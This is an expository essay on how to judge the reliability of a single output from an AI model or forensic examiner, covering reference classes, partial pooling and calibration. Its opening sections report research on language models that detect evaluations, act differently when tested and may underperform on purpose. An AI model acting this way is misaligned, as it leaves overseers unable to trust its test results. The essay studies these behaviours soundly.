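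Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 smaller models whose weights anyone can download, and 24 did better than chance at detecting tests. The best had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions improved detection more than making it larger did. But when the researchers used prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, the best score fell to 0.62, and several models that had seemed good at detection dropped to about chance. Those models had mostly recognised what benchmark questions look like, much as some Houston examiners recognised the packaging.

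### How much can detection distort an error rate?

Detection distorts a test result only if the model also behaves differently when it detects a test. Let h be the share of test cases that the model treats as tests, and f the share of real cases that it mistakes for tests. Suppose its error rate is a on cases it treats as tests and b on cases it treats as real, and that the test cases are otherwise just like the real ones. Then:

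measured error rate = h × a + (1 − h) × b

error rate in use = f × a + (1 − f) × b

Subtracting the first from the second gives:

error rate in use − measured error rate = (h − f) × (b − a)

For example, a model might treat 80% of test cases and 30% of real cases as tests, and err in 1% of the cases it treats as tests and 3% of the others. Its measured error rate would be 1.4%, but its error rate in use would be 2.4%. The gap disappears if the model can't tell tests from real cases, since it then treats the same share of each as tests. It also disappears if the model behaves the same way whether or not it treats a case as a test, since the two error rates are then equal.

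The same formula shows how much blinding helps in forensic science. In a declared study, examiners know that every case is a test, so h is 1. In Houston's first 25 blind firearms cases, h was about 0.12, counting only the suspicions that examiners reported. On that count, recognising a test affects the blind programme's results about an eighth as much as it affects a declared study's.

### What the model represents and what it does

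A model can also carry information about whether it is in a test without showing it. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity instead of its answers. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six open models they examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each. Yet only 0.2% to 6% of responses, depending on the model, contained even a weak hint that the model was being tested. The probe's score for a prompt also didn't predict whether the response would contain such a hint. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models it was no better than the correlation for a random direction in the model's activity.

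Nayan and colleagues found a similar difference between internal activity and answers. When they reworded a set of prompts, one model's accuracy at saying whether it was in a test fell from 58% to 34%, but a probe of its internal activity still distinguished test prompts from non-test prompts almost perfectly. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

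Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. In one model, framing lowered compliance by 44 percentage points. Since the models on average behaved slightly better when told that the situation was real than when told about a grader, the drop in compliance after mentioning a grader may not mean that they were behaving well just for the examiner.

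Another experiment went against the simple suspicion that models behave better when they think they are being tested. The researchers directly altered the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Shifting it towards "test" made the model comply with more harmful requests, and shifting it towards "deployment" made it comply with fewer, a change of 7.5 percentage points. One possible explanation, which Li and colleagues mention, is that a model may behave badly in a simulation because nothing there has real consequences. Models may also deliberately underperform on tests of ability. Test results can therefore be wrong in either direction, and b − a in the formula can be negative.

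Models that detect tests well do not necessarily change their behaviour much either. Among the open models, the better a model was at recognising tests, the less it tended to be affected by how a harmful request was framed (a correlation of −0.79). This was the only significant correlation among the 15 that Nayan and colleagues calculated between their measures of awareness. A developer who reports one "awareness score" therefore tells us little about how far to adjust the benchmark results.

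The problem is more pressing for the leading models, which mention being tested much more often. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heidari and colleagues describe a more recent case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. A doctor, though, needs to know whether a model is worse at diagnosing pneumonia when it takes the patient to be real, and the rate at which it refuses harmful requests doesn't measure that.

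### Tests made from real work

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. Li and colleagues describe one way to do this, which Marcus Williams and colleagues proposed on OpenAI's alignment blog in 2025. Testers take a past conversation with a real user, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. The user's request is genuine, so it does not look like a benchmark question.

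But the rest of the conversation still contains another model's writing. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages, the original model's identity still explained between 8% and 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models where possible. A company about to release a new model has no conversations from it yet, but may have plenty from its predecessor.

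Testers who use real conversations also lack known right answers to check the model against. A transcript can show them that a model refused a request or deleted a file without permission, but not whether a diagnosis was right. Houston's quality team knows the right answers but struggles to make its cases look real. A hospital could get both realism and known answers by replaying the records of past patients whose diagnoses were confirmed by surgery or later tests. Those patients would not be typical, since doctors confirm some diagnoses much more often than others. But the hospital could reuse the records, because a model that keeps no memory between cases will not recognise one from last year, whereas a Houston examiner may recognise a gun from an earlier test.

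Suppose a laboratory and a hospital both solved these problems and ran thousands of undetected tests. A judge would then know how often the laboratory is wrong under working conditions, but only on the mix of cases its quality team had invented. The bullet in evidence may have passed through a body and hit a wall, and Stout told Undark that his team is still working out how to make mock bullets that look like that. The hospital would know the model's error rate on last year's patients. A doctor with a diagnosis for today's patient would still not know whether the model had treated this case as real or as a test and, based on Heidari and colleagues' evidence, would be unlikely to find out by reading the model's response.

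## Which error rate applies to the case at hand?

In an invented example, a hospital tests how well a model spots collapsed lungs on 10,000 chest X-rays with known answers, and the model gets 2% of them wrong. Today's patient is 84 and has a pacemaker. She is too ill to leave her bed, so a radiographer takes her X-ray with a portable machine. The test included 200 portable X-rays of patients over 80, and the model got 6% of those wrong. Fifteen of those 200 patients had a pacemaker, and the model made no mistakes on them. The model's error rate for today's patient could therefore be put at 2%, 6% or zero, depending on which group she is compared with.

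Deciding which error rate applies to a case is an instance of the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of past cases whose error rate we apply to the present case, and every case belongs to many such groups.

| Reference class | Tests | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval or bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chest X-rays | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 1.7% to 2.3% |
| Portable X-rays of patients over 80 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 3% to 10% |
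| The same, with a pacemaker | 15 | 0 | 0% | below 18% |

Narrower groups resemble the patient more closely but contain fewer tests. A model with a 2% error rate would get all 15 pacemaker X-rays right 74% of the time, and one with a 6% error rate would do so 40% of the time. Those 15 tests therefore hardly help us choose between the two error rates.

Groups can also overlap without one containing the other. Suppose the model errs on 1% of X-rays from this brand of machine and on 5% of all X-rays showing a pacemaker. Neither figure is the error rate for X-rays from this brand of machine that show a pacemaker, and there may be no tests of that combination. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are more than a million combinations.

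*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) describes legal scholars' debate over this question. Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argued in 2007 that the difficulty of choosing a reference class limits the value of statistical models in court. In 2009 Edward Cheng suggested using model selection, the methods statisticians use to decide how much detail a model should have. On this approach, a narrower group is worth using only if it improves predictions for new cases. In the hospital's data, portable X-rays of older patients easily meet this standard, because at a 2% error rate, 200 X-rays would produce 12 or more errors less than once in 1,000 times. The pacemaker group does not meet it, because 15 X-rays without an error would be unsurprising at a 6% error rate. So 6% is the best of the three figures for this patient, although it does not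 account for her pacemaker.

### Partial pooling

Picking one group discards the information in the others. Partial pooling instead estimates a group's error rate as a compromise between its own results and the rate in a broader group:

estimate = (errors in the group + k × broader rate) / (tests in the group + k)

The broader rate counts as much as evidence from k tests. k should be small if error rates differ a lot between groups, and large if they are similar. In the table below, the formula first moves the rate for older patients with portable X-rays towards 2%, then moves the pacemaker rate towards that adjusted rate. The second column gives the standard deviation of group rates around 2% that each k implies.

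| k | Spread of group rates | Estimate for portable X-rays, over 80 | Estimate with a pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.1 points | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 1.4 points | 4.7% | 4.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.4 points | 2.7% | 2.6% |

A group's estimate depends mostly on its own error rate when it has many tests and mostly on the broader rate when it has few. The 15 clean results lower the pacemaker estimate only a little, which is about as much as so small a sample justifies.

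The hospital can estimate k by checking how much more its groups' error rates vary than they would by chance. This requires separating real differences between cases from random variation, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows how to do that for AI agents. In one of its examples, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 35%, which is not its rate on any task. Running each task many times would reveal both rates, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about tasks outside the test or correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

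Partial pooling assumes that nothing known in advance sets a group apart from the similar groups it is pooled with. But a radiologist may know that a pacemaker hides part of the lung's edge, where signs of a collapse often appear. Then 4% is probably too low, and someone has to judge by how much.

### The dispute after PCAST

The dispute over PCAST's 2016 report was also about how far to rely on such judgement and how far on measured rates. PCAST wanted courts to hear measured error rates and the examiner's results in proficiency tests. It wrote that without estimates of accuracy, an examiner's statement that two samples are similar is "scientifically meaningless", and that no amount of training or experience can make up for that. PCAST also had evidence that jurors underestimate error rates. In an online experiment, mock jurors put the chance of a false fingerprint match at about 1 in 5.5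 million, while the FBI's own studies pointed to one in several hundred.

The FBI objected on the day the report came out, in *Comments on: President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2016). It rejected the claim that proficiency testing is "the only way" to establish validity as applied. It cited a 2009 National Academy of Sciences report, which recommended blind proficiency tests to check an individual examiner's accuracy, not to measure error rates. This is an odd passage to cite against PCAST, which wanted the tests for much the same purpose. The FBI also complained that PCAST had invented its own criteria and never said how many black-box studies a method needs. But it did not propose another way for a court to find out how accurate a particular examiner is.

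In *Proficiency Tests to Estimate Error Rates in the Forensic Sciences* (2011), Jonathan Koehler calls a field's overall error rate a "first pass" estimate of the chance of error in a particular case. Someone forecasting whether a baseball player will get a hit should likewise start from the average, about one hit in four chances, then adjust for an injury, a tough pitcher or the wind. In Koehler's words, "the base rate is the anchor". To get a trustworthy anchor, he would choose examiners at random from all those who testify, with no right to opt out, and model the test samples on a random selection of real cases.

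Koehler doubts that courts can learn much from individual examiners' error rates. An examiner who makes 100 comparisons without a mistake could still have an error rate of up to about 3%, and Koehler expects that figure to cause anger and confusion at trial. Even people who understood it could dismiss it because the test conditions differed from those in the case. Some examiners agree that they have too few results of their own. In a model testimony by Eldridge and Champod, a fingerprint examiner reports more than 20 years of yearly tests without a false identification, but says an error rate computed from so few cases would not fairly reflect her performance.

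In *The Proficiency of Experts* (2018), Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell argue that judges should consider each expert's own record. Garrett is the law professor whose "1 in 18" figure David Kaye attacked. He and Mitchell point out that American judges usually qualify experts on their credentials and experience, which are often poor guides to performance, and often refuse to let the other side see an expert's test results. They collected fingerprint proficiency tests from 1995 to 2016 and found "surprisingly high rates" of false identifications. They want judges to demand proof of proficiency from any expert whose method relies on personal judgement. When an expert merely reports a machine's result, they think the court should examine the machine's reliability.

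Partial pooling largely reconciles Koehler with Garrett and Mitchell, because it starts from the field's error rate and adjusts it for the examiner's record. Suppose the field's false positive probability is 1% and k is 100. The estimate falls to 0.5% for an examiner with no false identifications in 100 different-source comparisons and rises to 2.5% for one with four. The record matters most when it is bad, as it would have been for the participant who made most of the false identifications in the FBI and Noblis study of 2022. A good record means less if the tests were easy, as they often are. The president of a leading commercial test provider admitted that "easy tests are favored by the community".

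### Weighing the evidence in the case

In *Finding the way forward for forensic science in the US* (2017), Evett, Berger and three other forensic scientists argue that PCAST asked for the wrong thing. In their view, an examiner should not declare an identification at all, so there should be no categorical answer for an error rate to describe. The examiner should instead give a likelihood ratio for the observations in the case and leave the jury to combine it with the other evidence.

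Evett and colleagues want to test experts by having them state how strongly the evidence supports one claim over another, rather than by counting their errors. They would call strong support for a false claim "misleading" rather than wrong, much as a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of sun is not wrong if it rains. Good experts would give high likelihood ratios when two samples share a source and low ones when they do not. Experts would also learn from the feedback, which is another reason Evett and colleagues dislike quoting a fixed error rate in court.

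Unlike an average error rate, this approach can distinguish between two identifications by the same examiner, one based on a clear print with many matching details and the other on a smudge. But it doesn't avoid the reference class problem, as one of Evett and colleagues' own examples shows. Police find some material on a suspect's clothing, and the scientist needs to know how often innocent people carry such material. The ideal survey would cover people like the suspect, in the same area, at the time of the arrest, but the scientist has an older survey of slightly different people from somewhere else. Evett and colleagues conclude that the perfect database never exists, so a knowledgeable scientist must judge how relevant the survey is.

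Evett and colleagues are right that someone must judge, but PCAST's worry remains because a jury can't tell good judgement from bad by listening to it. Testing how well a scientist's likelihood ratios hold up requires many cases with known answers, and the results apply only to cases reasonably like those. Evett and colleagues accept that scientists should show courts how they perform under controlled conditions. They differ from PCAST mainly on whether the court should hear the examiner's average performance or the weight of this particular comparison. The second is more useful where the expert's likelihood ratios have held up in tests.

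### The range of validation

Sometimes none of the available groups is close enough to the case at hand. The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried uses "range of validation" for the conditions under which researchers have tested a method. He recommends identifying those conditions, because a lawyer may be able to argue that nobody has tested the method on facts of this type. For example, software that interprets mixed DNA samples may be highly accurate with two contributors and fail with more. A low error rate is not evidence that a method is reliable outside its range of validation, however many tests the rate is based on.

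Biedermann points out that courts must then decide where the range ends and whether the case falls inside it. This is harder than checking features one at a time, because a combination of features can fall outside the range even when each feature is within it. For example, researchers may have tested the software on mixtures from four people and on tiny amounts of DNA, but never on a tiny amount of DNA from four people.

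The generality problem in philosophy is a version of the reference class problem. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. But the process behind any belief fits many descriptions. A doctor who believes the model's report is relying on a computer, on a model that reads X-rays, and on a model reading a portable X-ray of an old woman with a pacemaker. The error rate differs between these descriptions, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists have no principled way to say which description to use. If the description is so narrow that it fits only this X-ray, the process is either always right or always wrong. Reliabilists need an answer because their theory makes justification depend on it, but a doctor can manage without one because she needs only a reasonable probability, which she can estimate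 from several groups of cases.

### Good, bad and ugly fingerprints

Blind tests at a Houston laboratory show roughly how much error rates can differ between groups. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2021), from a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, summarises a study of 376 latent prints that the laboratory's quality team put into 144 mock cases over two years. Examiners decided whether each print was good enough to search in a fingerprint database, ran the search, and compared the print with the candidates it returned. The researchers separately scored the prints with software that rates image quality from 0 to 100. They called a print good if it scored above 65, bad from 45 to 65, and ugly below 45.

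| Quality | Prints | Correct | Missed the true source | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 133 | 67.7% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Bad | 114 | 54.4% | 43.0% | 2.6% |
| Ugly | 126 | 31.0% | 52.4% | 16.7% |

Overall, examiners reached the correct conclusion for about 51% of the prints. That average is far too high for an ugly print. Grouping cases by print quality is also practical, because the software can score a print before anyone knows the examiner's conclusion.

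Most of the misses were due to the database search. It had returned the right candidate for only two of the about 150 prints whose true source the examiners missed. The true source appeared among the top ten candidates 41.7% of the time, although the researchers had expected 53.4% from the quality of the prints. So the 52.4% for ugly prints describes the laboratory's whole process, including the database. That figure applies when a detective hears that an ugly print had no match, but it would be unfair to judge an examiner by it when they compare a print with one named suspect, because that involves no search.

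A defendant whose print the laboratory has "identified" cares about false identifications rather than misses. Examiners in the study made no false identifications at any level of print quality. By the rule of three, the rate for ugly prints could still be as high as 3 in 126, or 2.4%. Poor quality clearly led to more misses, but the study is too small to show whether it also leads to more false identifications.

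### Predicting success on a single question

Educational testers have long treated an answer as the result of both a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Their method, item response theory, can also measure the proficiency of fingerprint examiners, according to CSAFE. The method estimates a question's difficulty from past answers to it, so it usually can't make predictions about a new question.

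Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, get around this by rating what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales, which cover kinds of reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual a question is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to a top level of 5 or above. In a well-known psychology test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Asking where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

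The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. For each model, they trained a small program, called an assessor, to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would get it right. The assessor also used a nineteenth rating, for how hard the answer is to guess. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low.

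Zhou and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well the assessors separated questions the model got right from those it got wrong. A benchmark average scores 0.5, no better than guessing, because it assigns every question the same chance of success. The assessors averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of their training, and 0.75 on benchmarks left out entirely. An 8-billion-parameter language model trained to make the same predictions from the question text matched the assessors on familiar tasks but did worse on new tasks.

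According to Microsoft's web page on ADeLe, the method predicts the performance of models such as GPT-4o with about 88% accuracy. That figure seems to be the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which was 0.88. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the predictions were right.

To estimate how much such an assessor would help someone judge a single answer, suppose a model gets 84% of questions right, about the same as OpenAI's o1 in the study. Suppose also that the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and that we set the cut-off so that half of the right answers score above it.

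| AUROC | Error rate above the cut-off | Error rate below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 24% |
| 0.84 | 3% | 26% |

This is an improvement on 16% for everyone, but 3% is still high for a drug dose, and it applies only to familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the assessors lost the most accuracy for reasoning models, which included the strongest models tested. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in their question set, particularly a shortage of very hard questions. Models have since improved a great deal, so questions hard enough to reveal their limits are now even scarcer.

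The ratings may also be wrong. Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked language models to label the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. All the models struggled with the hard questions, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. Judging overall difficulty is a different task from applying a detailed scale for one ability, so these results don't refute the method. But if the rater overlooks what makes a question hard, the assessor will be too confident on the questions where a warning matters.

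*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ratings to estimate, before a model answers, the risk that it will fail. Another approach is to have the model predict its own performance. In *RPRA* (2026), models predicted how a judge model would score their answers, and their success "varied wildly" between datasets. Small models typically did no better than random guessing. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which also studies self-assessment, found performance easier to predict on retrieval tasks than on commonsense reasoning. An error predictor's own error rate therefore also depends on the type of question, so anyone who relies on its prediction for one output faces the reference class problem again.

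### Asking for the nearest cases

A judge who receives a prediction that a convict will reoffend may find 18 scales of little use. Lau and Biedermann, in *Assessing AI Output in Legal Decision-Making with Nearest Neighbors* (2020), propose that the judge ask for the most similar past cases, much as lawyers look for precedents. The system would search its data for the people whose features are closest to the convict's, and the judge could compare them with him. The method doesn't require the source code and works with many existing kinds of AI. They present it as extra information for the court, not as a complete test.

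If the judge can see the neighbours themselves, he may notice something that a percentage would hide. For example, the 15 nearest people might share the convict's age and record but all have been homeless on release, while the convict has a family to return to. The judge can also learn from the distances, because if even the nearest case is far away, the system is probably working outside the range of cases it was validated on.

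Someone still has to define "near". The neighbours will be people of the same age if the distance measure gives a lot of weight to age, and different people if it favours the type of offence, so the choice of reference class is hidden in the formula. Neighbours from the training data also make the system look more accurate than it is, because it learned from their outcomes. To estimate the error rate, the court should ask for similar cases that the developer kept out of training. There may be only a handful, and 15 neighbours without an error would again leave an upper bound of 18% on the error rate.

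### Building tests to match the case

If too few similar cases are on record, someone can run new tests. Abebe and colleagues want defence lawyers to be able to demand such tests of software that produces evidence against their clients. In one of their examples, a DNA program is right on 99% of mixtures and always wrong on the remaining 1%, so it is certain to fail if the defendant's sample belongs to that 1%.

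Under their proposal, the defence chooses the standard the program must meet and a set of test groups that share features with the case. The program passes only if it meets the standard in every group. Suppose the crime scene sample contains 100 to 200 picograms of DNA from two people, one of whom contributed about three times as much as the other. One group could consist of two-person mixtures with that amount of DNA, another of mixtures analysed on the same make of equipment, and a third of mixtures with ratios between 2:1 and 4:1. If a group has too few samples to estimate the error rate with confidence, the program fails, so the burden of missing data falls on the side that wants to use the software.

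There is good reason to give the defence this power. Abebe and colleagues note that the chief executive of the company behind TrueAllele, a leading DNA program, co-authored seven of the eight validation studies on one list and was thanked for his advice in the eighth. But they also acknowledge that the defence could demand tests on so many narrow groups that no software could pass. Courts can limit this to some extent, because the rules of evidence let them exclude tests that are irrelevant to the case.

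A program can also fail a group by chance. Suppose it has a 2% error rate in every group, and fails a group if it makes four or more errors in 50 tests. It will fail any one group less than 2% of the time. But if the defence picks 20 separate groups, the program will fail at least one of them about 30% of the time, and with 100 groups about 83% of the time. A vendor can also exploit chance by advertising the program's best-scoring group. Courts could reduce both problems by requiring each side to name its groups before seeing any results, and by setting a stricter standard for failure when there are many groups.

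Matched tests are easiest where testers can make cases with known answers. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people in the same amounts and proportions as the crime scene sample, as often as it can afford to. The hospital can't make its test cases, so it would have to look elsewhere for patients over 80 with a pacemaker and a collapsed lung. If 20 hospitals each contributed 15 portable X-rays of patients over 80 with pacemakers, and the model got all 300 right, the upper bound on its error rate for such patients would fall from 18% to 1%.

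## What does a model's stated confidence say about one output?

If 20 hospitals pool their X-rays, they still get one error rate for a whole group of patients. A model can attach a separate number to each image, such as 95% confidence that this patient has a collapsed lung. We can only find out whether such numbers are right by comparing many of them with what the patients actually had, so we still have to choose a reference class.

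### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the outputs it gives 90% confidence are right. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort outputs into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of outputs in its bin.

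Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives 90% confidence to five answers, of which four are right, and 60% to the other five, of which two are right. Then:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.15

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A perfect score is zero. For the same ten answers:

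Brier score = (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225

To compute the AUROC, we pair each right answer with each wrong one. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and the same confidence in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

ECE measures calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy, while AUROC measures discrimination, or how reliably wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, as two other sets of confidence scores for the same ten answers show.

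| Confidence in the two sets of five answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 99% and 98% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.71 |

A model that states 60% confidence in every answer and gets six out of ten right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reader decide which answers to check. Replacing scores of 90% and 60% with 99% and 98% keeps the answers in the same order, but anyone who took the new scores at face value would expect almost no mistakes.

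ECE also depends on the bins. If answers at 95% confidence are right 85% of the time, and equally many answers at 85% are right 95% of the time, narrow bins give an ECE of 0.10. A single bin from 80% to 100% gives zero. The Brier score avoids bins and rewards honesty. If a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, its expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

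The expected Brier score for an answer is lowest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the probability that the answer is correct, p. Even then, the score is p(1 − p), which is larger for answers that could easily be right or wrong. The Brier score therefore depends on how hard the questions are as well as on calibration.

Most benchmarks already record whether each answer is right, so developers could report calibration by also collecting a confidence score for each. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and finds no calibration results in any of them.

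### What one score can hide

Suppose a model makes 1,000 diagnoses, each with 90% confidence, and 900 are right. It may be right on 99% of the 500 that concern common diseases and on 81% of the 500 that concern rare ones. The score is perfectly calibrated across all 1,000, but a patient with a rare-disease diagnosis faces a 19% chance of error.

In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) found such differences in JEV, a commercial model that chooses from a list of options and gives each a probability. Its ECE was only 0.034 over 6,020 questions, but ranged from 0.033 to 0.193 on individual sets of questions. When JEV gave its answer a probability of at least 90%, it was wrong 3.9% of the time on biosecurity questions and 7.5% of the time on cybersecurity questions. On questions about biology papers, it was wrong on 8 of 21 such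 answers, or 38%. A user who set a 90% threshold after testing the model on biosecurity questions would therefore underestimate its error rate on the questions about papers.

Users also need to know what a score measures. JEV returns a field labelled "confidence". Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares worked out that this is the top probability, rescaled so that a random guess scores zero. For a four-option question, a top probability of 50% gives a "confidence" of 0.33. Treating the field as a probability raised the overall ECE to 0.091.

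Philosophers disagree about what group calibration implies for an individual. On a common view, if risk scores are calibrated within each racial group, a score means the same thing for anyone who receives it. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that supporters give no argument for inferring one person's probability from a fact about the group. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because we can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the sets we care about. This is good practical advice, but someone still has to choose the sets. For example, a doctor who cares about rare diseases needs a score that researchers have checked on rare diseases.

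### Multicalibration

One response is to require calibration in many groups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The lender's predictions are perfectly calibrated for the community, but well-qualified members cannot get loans. A multicalibrated predictor is approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap.

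Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use repeated correction to build a predictor that is calibrated within each group. Their algorithm looks for a group and a confidence level at which the average prediction is wrong, shifts those predictions, and looks again. In the 1,000-diagnosis example, it would move the common diseases to 99% and the rare ones to 81%, which lowers the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.082. Each correction reduces the squared error, so the process has to end.

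The collection of groups can be very large, because the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. For example, 20 yes-or-no features give 77,520 groups defined by four of them. The size of each group matters much more than the number of groups, because each must be large enough to measure. Users must also be able to recognise a group's members in advance. Otherwise, a critic could wait for the results, collect the cases that turned out better than predicted, and complain that the model had underestimated them. Calibration for every possible group, including groups of one, would require perfect predictions.

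Multicalibration also covers only the groups in the collection. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) presents a method for finding others automatically. The method uses a language model's internal representations of its inputs to learn where the model's confidence is too high or too low. It found regions of both kinds that overall measures had missed.

### When two calibrated scores disagree

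Dawid shows that ordinary calibration is a weak requirement. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, and so is one with a crystal ball who always gives 0% or 100% correctly. The first forecaster is miscalibrated, however, if we check only the odd-numbered days. Dawid's strictest test checks every subset of days that could be picked using the forecaster's information. Two forecasters with the same information who both pass this test must agree in the long run, but either could change any finite number of forecasts and still pass, so the test never determines the right probability for one particular day.

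The right forecasts also depend on what the forecaster knows. Someone who knows the wind speed will split the days that a less informed forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain into days with higher and lower chances, and both forecasters can be calibrated. Dawid concludes that "objective" individual risks do not exist.

The same thing can happen with scores for a model's diagnoses. In the invented table below, each cell shows the share of diagnoses that are right, and all four cells cover the same number of diagnoses.

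| | Full patient record | Sparse patient record |
|---|---|---|
| Common disease | 100% | 80% |
| Rare disease | 80% | 20% |

Team A bases its confidence score only on the disease, giving 90% to common diseases and 50% to rare ones. Team B bases its score only on the record, giving 90% to full records and 50% to sparse ones. Both scores are perfectly calibrated. But for a rare disease diagnosed from a full record, Team A's score is 50% and Team B's is 90%.

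*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) proves that people who share data can largely resolve such disputes. The two teams collect the cases where one score is well above the other and count how many outputs were right. For rare diseases with full records, 80% were right, so both teams change their scores to 80%. They do the same for common diseases with sparse records. Each correction again lowers the squared error, so the two scores soon agree on almost every case.

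But the two teams may agree on the wrong number. Both still give the model a 50% chance of being right about rare diseases with sparse records, when it is right only 20% of the time. The procedure stops because the teams agree, although another calibration check would catch the error. Some errors would escape any check of this kind. Roth and colleagues compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God has already picked half the days at random to be wet. No one could use rainfall records to work out which of the two worlds they were in.

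The models may still disagree about a few people, such as the hypothetical Kasey, who is in the last 1%. Roth and colleagues have no way to find Kasey's true probability. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts, which is practical because there are few cases. A hospital could likewise compare two well-tested scores for each diagnosis and have a doctor review the diagnoses where the scores differ.

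### Where the numbers come from

One source is the probabilities a language model uses to pick each token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This gives long answers low probabilities, since 20 tokens at 95% each give only 36%, so researchers often use the geometric mean, which is 95% here. The result also depends on wording, because "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" split the probability of one diagnosis. Wording matters less in multiple-choice tests. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models' token probabilities were generally well calibrated on such tests, according to *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026). However, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that further training these models to be assistants worsens their calibration. Many companies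 do not reveal token probabilities.

Users can ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model and needs only one run, but the stated number may partly reflect how the user phrased the request. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

A third source of confidence scores is agreement between repeated samples. If a model gives the same diagnosis in 17 of 20 runs, the score is 85%. Researchers usually group answers by meaning, so that a change of wording doesn't count as disagreement. A low score can be misleading when a question has several right answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods of estimating confidence and found that as the number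 of right answers grew, models became more accurate but their estimated confidence fell. The effect was stronger in larger models, which know more of the answers.

Finally, researchers can train a probe or another small program to use a model's internal activity or written reasoning to predict whether its answer is right. Training requires many graded answers, and the program may do worse on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on.

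### Errors the model makes every time

Repeated sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, not how far they are from the truth. If a model gives a particular drug dose with probability 98%, 15 runs will all give that dose 74% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) raises the same problem for models that reason before answering.

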